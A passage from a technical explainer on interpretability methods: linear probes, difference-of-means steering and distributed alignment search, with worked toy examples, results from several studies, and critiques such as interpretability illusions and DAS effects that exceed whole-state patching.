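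Decoding was best at a fairly small λ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the difference of means. The effects on the output were strongest when λ was at least ten times the average variance per coordinate. For truthfulness, a direction close to the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means. The two directions had low cosine similarity, so most of each push along the probe-like direction was not along the difference of means.

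The difference of means did not always have the largest effect. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27% to 56% larger effect, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for decoding and intervening. With matched texts, a direction close to the best truthfulness probe in Gemma had 1.3 times the effect of the difference of means. They suggest that Gemma's difference of means contains a large component that helps with neither decoding nor intervening. The difference of means contains every difference between the two sets of examples, including confounds and chance differences in high-variance directions.

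Logistic regression and the difference of means sometimes give nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two in a Llama and a Qwen model. The average cosine similarity between their directions was 0.98 to 0.99 for compassion and 0.94 for honesty in Llama, but 0.80 for honesty in Qwen. A strong penalty on the probe's weights can produce such agreement, because it pulls logistic regression towards the difference of means when the classes are equally large. The usefulness of a probe's direction for interventions can therefore depend on training settings that researchers often treat as minor details.

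In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B using a sparse autoencoder, which approximates an activation as a sum of many features, few of them active at once. Switching off the features that best matched the probe's weights flipped 6.1% of the model's true-or-false answers. The figure rose to 17.6% when they also took into account how active each feature was. This gives some indirect support to the distinction between filters and patterns, because a large weight on a feature that hardly varies is a poor guide to how activations change with the concept.

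### Equal accuracy, unequal directions

Probes can therefore be equally accurate at every layer even though their directions differ greatly in how useful they are for interventions. Suppose a later layer in the two-coordinate example has removed the noise from the first coordinate, so that x₁ = y and x₂ is still 0.1n. The best probe is now (1, 0), and a swap along it changes x₁ by the full 2. Accuracy is 100% and the model uses x₁ at both layers, but the swap makes 1% of the real change at the earlier layer and all of it at the later one. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model only starts to use the concept at the later layer.

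Using the difference of means at every layer avoids this particular mistake. Sadeghi and Becker did so in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers:

| Layer | Truthfulness: best AUROC | Truthfulness: effect | Sentiment: best AUROC | Sentiment: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

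The effect is the change in how strongly the model prefers true answers to false ones (for truthfulness) or positive words to negative ones (for sentiment), so the two concepts' effects are not on the same scale. For truthfulness, layers 10 and 20 have almost the same AUROC, but the effect is seven times as large at layer 10 as at layer 20. For sentiment, the AUROCs are also nearly equal, but the effect is more than three times as large at layer 20 as at layer 10.

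These ratios are approximate because Sadeghi and Becker set a separate limit at each layer on how much unrelated text could be disturbed. The difference of means may also suit some layers better than others. For truthfulness at layer 20, an intermediate direction had about 1.7 times the effect of the difference of means, but this was still far less than the effect at layer 10. Weak effects from several directions are therefore better evidence that the model doesn't use a layer's information than a weak effect from one.

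## How does distributed alignment search test for use?

Emneby and colleagues compared their probes with distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for the part of an activation that changes the output in a predicted way when swapped between two inputs. To predict the output after each swap, the researcher needs a hypothesis about how the network gets from the input to the answer.

### Causal models and interchange interventions

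The hypothesis is a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses two-digit addition as an example. Its causal model has a carry variable, which is 1 when the ones digits add up to ten or more and 0 otherwise. The carry and the two tens digits determine all but the last digit of the answer.

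In an interchange intervention, the researcher changes a run on one input, called the base, by inserting a value from a run on another input, called the source. Suppose the base is 17 + 25, with a carry of 1, and the source is 30 + 47, with a carry of 0. Running the causal model on the base with the source's carry gives 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 in the tens place and leaves the ones digit at 2, so the answer changes from 42 to 32.

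The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the network's activations. An answer of 32 is evidence that the swapped part contains the carry and that the network uses it. This is a strict test because 32 is the wrong answer to both sums. Copying everything from the source would give 77, and merely damaging the activation would rarely give 32. In an erasure experiment, the researcher usually predicts only that performance will fall.

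Huang and Chang swapped whole token vectors in their counting experiment. To isolate a carry, a researcher has to swap only part of a vector, and that part may not correspond to any particular set of neurons.

### The search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS to find this part by gradient descent. The procedure is:

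1. Write a causal model with an intermediate variable, such as the carry.
2. Choose a layer, a token position and the number k of dimensions to swap.
3. Collect pairs of base and source inputs, and use the causal model to work out the answer each swap should produce.
4. Start with a random rotation R. For each pair, rotate both activations, replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back and let the network finish.
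5. Adjust R so that the predicted answers become more probable. The network itself stays frozen.
6. Repeat the swaps on held-out pairs and count how often the network gives the predicted answer. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

If M is a matrix that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the new activation is

h_new = R⁻¹( M R h_source + (I − M) R h_base ).

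Writing r_1 to r_k for the first k rows of R, this is the same as

h_new = h_base + Σ_{i=1}^{k} (r_i · h_source − r_i · h_base) r_i.

With k = 1, this is the earlier swap along a single direction. In the two-coordinate example, DAS would find a direction close to the x₁ axis, because the later layers use only x₁.

### A network that computes AND

Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network to show why the rotation matters. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and it has to report whether both are true. Two hidden neurons contain the inputs rotated by 20°:

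h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and a positive value means true.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 0 | 0 | −1.80 |
| [1, 0] | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 |
| [0, 1] | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 |
| [1, 1] | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

The causal model stores each input in its own variable and then combines the two. With base [0, 1] and source [1, 1], swapping the first variable should make the answer true. If we try this by swapping the neuron h₁, the output becomes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means false, so the prediction fails.

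Rotating the hidden activation back by 20° gives two coordinates that equal x₁ and x₂. Swapping the first of these turns [0, 1] into [1, 1]. Rotating forward again gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, and the output is 0.08, which means true. Here we could work out the rotation from the weights, but DAS has to learn it.

The neuron h₁ is at least 0.60 whenever the first input is true and at most 0 otherwise, so a probe with a threshold of 0.3 decodes that input perfectly. But the probe's accuracy would not have shown us that h₁ also contains some of the second input, and h₂ some of the first. Because of this mixing, swapping h₁ alone leaves part of the first input's old value in place.

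An IIA needs a baseline, or a set of pairs in which the predicted answer changes often enough. In the example, there are 16 ways to choose a base and a source, and swapping h₁ gives the predicted answer in 15 of them, an IIA of 94%. But the causal model predicts a changed answer in only four cases, so making no swap would score 75%.

### When two relations become one answer

Geiger and colleagues then tested DAS on a network that had learned its task from examples. The input was four objects, each represented by a random vector, and the correct output was "true" if the first two were related in the same way as the last two. (A, A, B, B) is true because both pairs match, (A, B, C, D) is true because neither does, and (A, B, C, C) is false because only one does. The network had three hidden layers and classified all the held-out examples correctly.

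The obvious causal model first works out whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues compared it with two alternatives that also solve the task. One has only the left relation as an intermediate variable, and the other only has the identity of the first object. These are the IIAs for a network with 16 neurons per layer and 8 rotated coordinates for each variable:

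| Causal model and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations, DAS | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left relation only, DAS | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| First object's identity, DAS | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Both relations, best brute-force alignment | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Chance is about 0.50. The brute-force search tried groups of adjacent neurons without rotating anything. It missed some better groups, since rounding the learned rotation to the nearest single neurons gave 0.73 at layer 1, though this is still far below DAS's perfect score.

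The fall with depth occurs because the network combines the two relations to compare them. The output depends on a weighted sum of layer 3's neurons. If the relations were still in separate subspaces there, each would add its own contribution to this sum. Such a sum cannot determine whether two relations agree, for the same reason that no linear probe can compute XOR. The network must therefore have combined them by layer 3, so swapping one relation there can no longer give the right answer every time.

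A linear probe for the left relation could still be perfect at all three layers, because the network can keep the relation after combining it with the other. Geiger and colleagues do not report probe scores. If the probe were perfect throughout, its accuracy would not reveal the change that the IIA shows. Chance-level IIA at layer 3 means that this causal model no longer describes the remaining computation, not that the network never uses the relations.

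A layer can also be too early for an intervention to work. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports that a probe best decodes what a language model infers about its conversation partner's expertise at layer 8, but adding the corresponding difference in activations there has no effect on the output. The effect begins near layer 36. There is no such delay when the partner states their expertise openly. The experiment did not use DAS and covers one model and 28 basic conversations, so the exact layers may not carry over to other models.

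### A perfect score from two words

Even a perfect IIA may not show what the network has computed. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so not playing sitars doesn't entail not playing instruments.

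The causal model has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. DAS searched for both in the 768-coordinate vector of BERT's summary token. With 256 coordinates per variable, the IIA was 0.67 at layer 7, 1.00 at layer 9 and 0.86 at layer 11. This suggests that BERT has computed the relation between the words by layer 9 and stores it there.

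Geiger and colleagues then froze the subspace they had found for the entailment relation and trained a second rotation inside it to swap the identity of a single word. The IIA was 0.97 to 0.98. The subspace encoded the two words separately, and swapping both had the same effect as swapping the relation because later layers could compute the relation from the new words. In the equality network, the same test for the first object within the left relation's subspace gave an IIA of 0.51, so that network seems to store the relation itself.

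In principle, replacing both words at layer 0 would also change the answer exactly as the entailment variable predicts, before any layer has compared them. A high IIA at an early layer therefore doesn't establish that a concept first appears there, because the swap may have replaced only the inputs used to compute it. Similarly, a high probe score at layer 0 can come from the words. Researchers can check whether a swap replaced only the inputs by trying to swap each input separately.

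The scores from both experiments also come from the pairs used to train the rotation, so held-out scores would be more convincing. This is a minor worry for the equality network, where a rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 free parameters and was trained on 640,000 pairs. The worry is larger for BERT, where a rotation of 768 coordinates has about 295,000 free parameters and Geiger and colleagues used 24,000 training examples for the model with both variables.

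*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a variant of DAS to look for the carry in four-digit sums in two versions of a language model, taken from different stages of training. For each version, it used 1,024 pairs to train the intervention, 256 to choose the layer and settings, and 64 held-out pairs for the final test. In both versions, the search chose layer 7, just before the model computes the column that receives the carry. But neither intervention worked reliably on the held-out pairs, so the study could not confirm that it had found the carry.

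### Boundless DAS and price tags

Ordinary DAS leaves the number of dimensions to the researcher. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) points out that this requires a manual search over k, which is slow in a large model. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the number along with the rotation. Each rotated coordinate j gets a weight

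m_j = sigmoid((j − b₁)/β) · sigmoid((b₂ − j)/β),

where b₁ and b₂ are learned boundaries. The weight is close to 1 between the boundaries and close to 0 outside them. During training, the new coordinate is a blend, m_j times the source's value plus 1 − m_j times the base's. The constant β shrinks as training goes on, which sharpens the boundaries, and for the final test every weight becomes exactly 0 or 1.

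Wu and colleagues applied distributed alignment search to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional activations. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes if an amount of money lay between two limits and no otherwise, and Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. They tested four causal models, all of which would solve the task perfectly, so Alpaca's answers alone could not distinguish them.

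| Causal model | Variable to swap | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the amount above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both boundaries | Is it above the lower limit, and is it below the upper one? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket | The pair of limits | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the amount against each limit. The gap between the hypotheses is large, especially after accounting for the baselines. The comparison is not quite even, though, because the test swaps yes-or-no values for the two successful models and numbers for the others. Each figure is also the highest over many positions and seven layers, from the best of three training runs.

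For both successful models, the IIA was high a few tokens after the amount, around layer 10, and at the last token in later layers. It was low at the tokens in between. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca finishes the comparison at the earlier position and later copies the result to the last token, where it writes the answer. When the method found a variable, it needed only 5% to 10% of the coordinates, or about 200 to 400 of the 4,096.

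The best evidence comes from tests on new prompts. A rotation trained with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 had an IIA of 0.94, and 0.95 when tested with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. Adding irrelevant text before the instructions lowered the highest IIA from 0.86 to 0.83, as did asking for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". In the second case, the scores fell mainly in the top layers at the last token, as one would expect if the earlier layers store the result of the comparison and only the top layers turn it into a particular word.

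A failed search is weaker evidence because, as Wu and colleagues note, the model may store the variable in a highly nonlinear form, which no rotation can isolate, or may follow an algorithm nobody has thought to test.

### Probes and DAS on the same benchmarks

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared the two methods directly by using each to choose a single direction for the swap. Their 29 tasks mostly test English grammar. In one, the base is "The author near the senators", which should be followed by "is", and the source is "The authors near the senators", which should be followed by "are". They trained each method on 400 examples per task and tested it on 100 others, in Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

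They measured how much each swap raised the odds of the source's word over the base's word:

log( [p(base word) / p(source word)] before the swap × [p(source word) / p(base word)] after it ).

Zero means no effect. They took the best token position at each layer and averaged over layers and tasks. The results for the largest model were:

| Direction | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
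| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| First principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

On average, swapping along the probe's direction multiplied the odds by about 30, while swapping along the direction DAS found multiplied them by about 21,000. Linear discriminant analysis, an unregularised filter, barely did better than a random direction. The ordinary probe did slightly better than the difference of means here, unlike in most of Marks and Tegmark's comparisons.

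The selectivity column adapts Hewitt and Liang's control task. Arora and colleagues replaced the two correct words with "dog" and "give", trained each method again, and subtracted its effect on these arbitrary words from its effect on the correct ones. DAS lost most of its lead, and in the larger models it was less selective than the probe. However, the control affects the two methods differently, because the probe is trained only to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. Changing the words leaves the probe's direction the same, and there is little reason to expect that direction to favour "dog" over "give", whereas DAS can learn a new direction that does.

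A swap should also leave unrelated information alone. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests this in Llama-2-7B with facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. For example, if a swap replaces the continent in the activation for Paris with the one for Tokyo, the model should place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French. The Cause score is the share of cases in which the intended attribute changes correctly, the Iso score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same, and the final score is their average.

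| Part swapped | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Subspace from a linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Subspace from DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Subspace from multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The probe here is adversarial, trained to find the subspace whose removal most harms a classifier. Its score is less impressive than it looks, because making no swap would score about 50% by leaving every other attribute intact. DAS does better, but its subspaces still contain information about other attributes. Swapping the subspace for a city's continent also changed the time zone in 62% of cases. Huang and colleagues introduced multi-task DAS, which reduces this problem by also training the rotation to keep the other attributes unchanged.

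In their results with multi-task DAS, swapping a city's country already worked fairly well at layer 8, but the Iso score was only 0.5 at that layer and rose to 0.8 by layer 16. The model seems to separate the country from other attributes over these layers, although some pairs, such as country and language, remained hard to separate. A probe for the country alone would miss this change, since it could be equally accurate at both layers whether or not the country is separated from other attributes.

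MIB extends these comparisons to more tasks and models, but its baselines don't include a linear probe. It compares DAS with swapping the whole vector and with a mask that selects the most useful neurons. These are some of its IIAs for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Variable | DAS | Mask over neurons | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a multiple-choice question | 94% (100%) | 86% (100%) | 77% (100%) |
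| Position of the correct choice | 77% (91%) | 66% (73%) | 46% (68%) |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 54% (65%) | 47% (58%) | 35% (45%) |

All three methods score perfectly on the answer itself at their best layer, where using the whole vector works as well as using a carefully chosen subspace. DAS has a clearer advantage for the position of the correct choice, which a researcher has to separate from the answer's letter.

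*Addition in Four Movements* decoded carries at or near 100% accuracy, but Mueller and colleagues found only faint evidence for a carry variable in Llama and none in the smaller Gemma-2-2B. The studies used different set-ups, so their results don't directly contradict each other. The models may add numbers without a separate carry, or they may represent the carry in a form that no rotation can isolate.

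Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that adding nonlinear functions to DAS raised the average IIA for a city's continent in Llama from 75% to as much as 84%. For the carry, the only nonlinear version with a reported score reached 53%, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that the more flexible methods need further controls, because these methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model.

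## When does distributed alignment search mislead?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a rotation of a network's activations until swapping parts of the rotated activations between inputs produces the outputs that a causal model predicts. As with a probe, part of its success may come from the training. The swaps do change the output, but the network may never produce that change on its own.

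### Searching in random networks

Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the equality task. The input had 16 numbers, four for each object. DAS could not raise interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above chance when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. A wide random layer has many accidental connections to the output, and the search can find some that give the predicted answers.

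Geiger and colleagues conclude that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. The results for small networks support this, but those for wide networks show that chance can be too low a baseline. The Alpaca experiment uses a random rotation as its baseline, which does not solve the problem because the rotation is not trained. A better baseline is a rotation trained on an untrained network of the same size. This plays a similar role to a control task for a probe, since it measures what training the rotation can achieve when the network has learned nothing.

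### A direction made of two unrelated parts

In a trained network, DAS can succeed at a site that contributes almost nothing to the answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how. A swap along a direction changes the output only if the base and source activations differ along it and later layers respond to changes along it. These two properties can come from different parts of the direction:

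- A disconnected part differs between the inputs, but later layers ignore it.
- A dormant part would affect the output, but it has the same value for all the inputs.

Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes the output as 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x. The neuron h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ carries the input to the output. Now swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines h₁ and h₂. If the source input is x′, the hidden values become

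( (x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x ),

and the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′. The swap works exactly as well as swapping h₃, although h₃ has not changed.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave some milk to", where the next word should be "Mary". It finds this word partly by using the order in which the names first appear. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that encodes this order in both the residual stream and the hidden neurons of the MLP at the same layer. The MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. It compresses 3,072 hidden values to 768, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected from the MLP's output.

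The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log odds. At 100%, the model has no preference on average.

| Part swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that three attention heads known to copy the name do not read it.)

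The direction in the MLP removes almost half of the preference, but replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens it. The test sentences had new names, objects, places and templates, so overfitting does not explain this. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem because every update at a position passes through it, whereas information can bypass an MLP.

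### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that removing the disconnected part is an unreliable test. In the toy network, even the direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), has such a part. It is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along (0, 0.4, 0.2) alone gives only 20% of the original effect, so h₃ would also count as an illusion by this test.

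This figure depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length 1. If we rescale it, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, it has the full effect. But so does the illusory direction's remainder, because both remainders point along (0, 2, 1), the only direction that affects the output. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, so the objection holds, though for a different reason.

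Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, and they count this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often share a task, so one can matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own. The comparison with the whole MLP is more informative than either argument because it shows that this component does not normally push the answer that way.

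The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. For example, they trained one direction to make a larger GPT-2 model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such a direction only has to produce one particular answer, so its success is weak evidence of where the model stores facts.

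Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported dormant route as evidence of "latent causal structure". This is reasonable if we want to know what a network could be made to do. But a layer map should show what the network does with ordinary inputs, and a dormant route is misleading for that purpose.

### Nonlinear maps can align anything

The theory behind DAS, causal abstraction, allows any reversible map in place of the rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the map, any algorithm that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. They assume that:

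- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- no two inputs give the same activation at any layer, which Pimentel and colleagues also assumed for BERT;
- at every layer, some activation would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm;
- the network solves the task.

This is enough, roughly, because each activation identifies its input, so a flexible map can compute all the algorithm's variables and put each in its own coordinates. After a swap, these coordinates may describe a combination of values that no real input has. The inverse map can send that combination to an unused activation that produces the required output. The map then performs all the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

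The theorem only shows that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained nonlinear maps using reversible neural networks. On the equality task, rotations reproduced the earlier fall in IIA at layer 3. For the causal models with one or both relations, nonlinear maps reached near-perfect IIA at all three layers. The curve became flat, like many probe curves, and no longer showed that the network combines the relations as depth increases. When the network had random weights, IIA at layer 1 still exceeded 80%.

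The same problem appears in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the task with two names. Nonlinear maps reached near-perfect IIA in randomly initialised models of every size, and could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

Restricting the map to a rotation restores some of the differences. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, and the IIA of rotations roughly followed its accuracy, whereas the IIA of an eight-layer nonlinear map was near perfect throughout training. But Sutter and colleagues have no formal argument that a linear map is the right choice, and a rotation will miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly. The rotations' IIA also sometimes exceeded the network's accuracy,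 so the rotations may have learned part of the task themselves.

Testing on new words can expose some of this. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, the learned map had a low IIA. Testing on held-out pairs made from the same names would not have revealed this failure, just as a probe can pass a test on new sentences by memorising words.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

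Even a single direction can exaggerate a site's effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares learned directions with whole-state patching, which replaces the entire activation at a site and so requires no training. Patching a direction found by DAS often has a larger effect than patching the whole state, although part of the activation should not matter more than all of it.

To see how this can happen, let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let w be the gradient of the output, which measures how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. To first order, meaning that we treat the rest of the network as linear, whole-state patching changes the output by w · Δ. Swapping along a direction d of length 1 changes it by (w · d)(d · Δ). For any complete set of perpendicular directions d₁ to dₙ,

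Σ (w · dᵢ)(dᵢ · Δ) = w · Δ.

The effects of the individual directions add up to the effect of the whole, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the others have a combined effect in the opposite direction.

The toy network is linear, so these formulas are exact for it. If the input changes from 0 to 1, then Δ = (1, 0, 1) and w = (0, 2, 1), and the whole effect is 1.

| Direction d | w · d | d · Δ | Effect |
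|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), the neuron h₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, the illusory direction | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | −1.41 | 0.71 | −1 |
| (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), the best direction | 1.81 | 1.15 | 2.08 |

The directions in the top three rows are perpendicular, and their effects add up to 1. In a normal run, the effect of (1, −1, 0)/√2 exactly cancels that of the illusory direction. Swapping along the illusory direction alone removes this cancellation.

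The best direction lies halfway between w and Δ. Its effect is

½(w · Δ + |w| |Δ|) = (1 + √10)/2 ≈ 2.08,

over twice the effect of the whole activation. This doesn't mean that it isolates x better. The swap changes the hidden values from (0, 0, 0) to about (0.50, 0.63, 0.82), so h₂ takes a value that no input gives it. The rest of the activation's change would have an effect of −1.08.

DAS tends to find such directions because researchers usually train it with cross-entropy. This loss keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable, even when the answer is already more probable than the source input itself would make it. Training to match a particular effect doesn't reward overshooting it.

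Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this first at the last activation before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. Across 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, DAS trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than whole-state patching in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times that of whole-state patching, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, to a squared error that targets the effect of whole-state patching, the DAS effect was typically within about 3% of that target.

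### What this does to a layer map

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region inside six models with up to about a billion parameters. DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of them. One of their examples is the film review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", given to Qwen2.5-0.5B. The effects below are shares of the effect of replacing the whole input.

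| Site | Whole activation | DAS | DAS with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Second "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Last activation before the output | 1.00 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

(Inside the network, the whole-activation column gives the larger of two effects, that of swapping the site alone and the effect it adds when another region is also swapped.)

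On a map based on DAS, "cherished" at layer 10 would appear to matter more than "sweet" at layer 8, but whole-state patching reverses that order. Much of the difference between the two methods comes from attention. A learned direction can make the last position attend more strongly to a site, even where replacing the whole activation would barely change that attention. Freezing the attention patterns removed 58% of the amount by which DAS's effect exceeded that of whole-state patching, summed over all sites, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect.

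DAS had a significant effect at 4,300 sites where the whole activation had no significant positive effect. Most of these DAS effects were small (median 0.04), but about one in ten exceeded 0.43. A map that counts every significant DAS effect would mark all these sites as used.

One possible defence of DAS is that it correctly separates two features that cancel each other in the whole activation. For example, many of CausalGym's sentence pairs on grammatical number also change the noun itself, which could add a second feature. But when Tanyel and Ayvaz built pairs that change only the number, the excess at the last activation was just as large. A cancelling feature at the 4,300 sites would also make little difference to what the network does, because only the combined effect reaches the output.

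Changing the objective also had a large effect inside the network. When DAS was trained with a squared error targeting the effect of replacing the input, its effect at a typical site was still larger than that of replacing the whole activation. When the same loss targeted the effect of replacing the whole activation, DAS came close to matching it. This result is partly guaranteed by the training target, but it confirms that the size of a DAS effect depends on the objective the researcher chooses. It doesn't show that the new direction locates the concept better.

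The excess can also appear without any training. Outside the task with two names, the summed effects were 0.88 times the effect of the whole for the difference of means and 0.93 times for the average gradient, but the direction halfway between these two had 2.11 times the effect of the whole.

These findings change how to read the CausalGym benchmark, where DAS had by far the largest effects. The published scores for DAS were typically 2.1 to 3.1 times those for whole-state patching, depending on model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the released code swaps the token positions of the base and the source, which matters in 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected this, the difference of means and the linear probes came close to whole-state patching on those tasks, so their published scores were too low. DAS still scored higher than whole-state patching on all 19 tasks at each of the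 five model sizes they re-ran. On the benchmark's selectivity measure, however, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task only in the two smallest of nine models.

One of the tasks concerns words like "no", which allow a later "ever". In Pythia-1B, the path that DAS traced through the sentence agreed with whole-state patching. But DAS still found an effect at "no" in later layers, where replacing the whole activation did almost nothing. A reader could easily conclude that the model still uses the information there.

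The comparison with copying the whole activation works only when the predicted answer is the source's own answer. In the addition example, swapping only the carry should give a different answer from copying the whole activation, so the whole-activation result is not an upper limit for a correct DAS result. The same problem arises in RAVEL, where a swap must leave other attributes unchanged. Copying the whole activation at one site can also have little effect if the network has copies of the information elsewhere, and Tanyel and Ayvaz checked combinations of at most two regions.

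### Activations outside the normal range

Interventions often create activations that no input would produce, such as the value of 0.63 in h₂. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a class whose activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point √2 · r from the centre, which is outside the disc. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates being swapped.

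In each of three common methods tested, including Boundless DAS on a language model with 7 billion parameters, the changed activations differed from natural ones by more than natural activations differ from each other.

This is harmless if the activation is unusual only in directions that later layers ignore. It becomes a problem when the unusual value activates a route that the network does not normally use. That route may produce the answer the causal model predicts, so IIA will not detect it. It may also change the network's behaviour in situations that the test pairs don't cover. Grant and colleagues reduced the divergence in the Boundless DAS experiment, without losing accuracy, by adding a loss that keeps the changed activations closer to natural ones.

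Checking only the size of a swap is not enough, because in the toy network the best direction changes the activation by a vector of length 1.15, shorter than the natural difference of 1.41.

### More than one valid explanation

A high IIA also doesn't show that the causal model is the only one that fits. Geiger and colleagues obtained an IIA of 0.99 at layer 1 of their equality network with 32 neurons per layer, both for the model with two relations and for the one with only the left relation. These models are compatible, since the simpler one just leaves out a step, but incompatible models can also fit. Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025), which shows that many algorithms can be aligned with the same network.

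The location of a variable can also be ambiguous. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the hidden layer of their toy network can make the illusory direction take over the role of h₃, so the choice between the two depends on how we describe the network. The choice is less arbitrary in GPT-2, because a similar rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, which are separate components.

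### Checks for a DAS layer map

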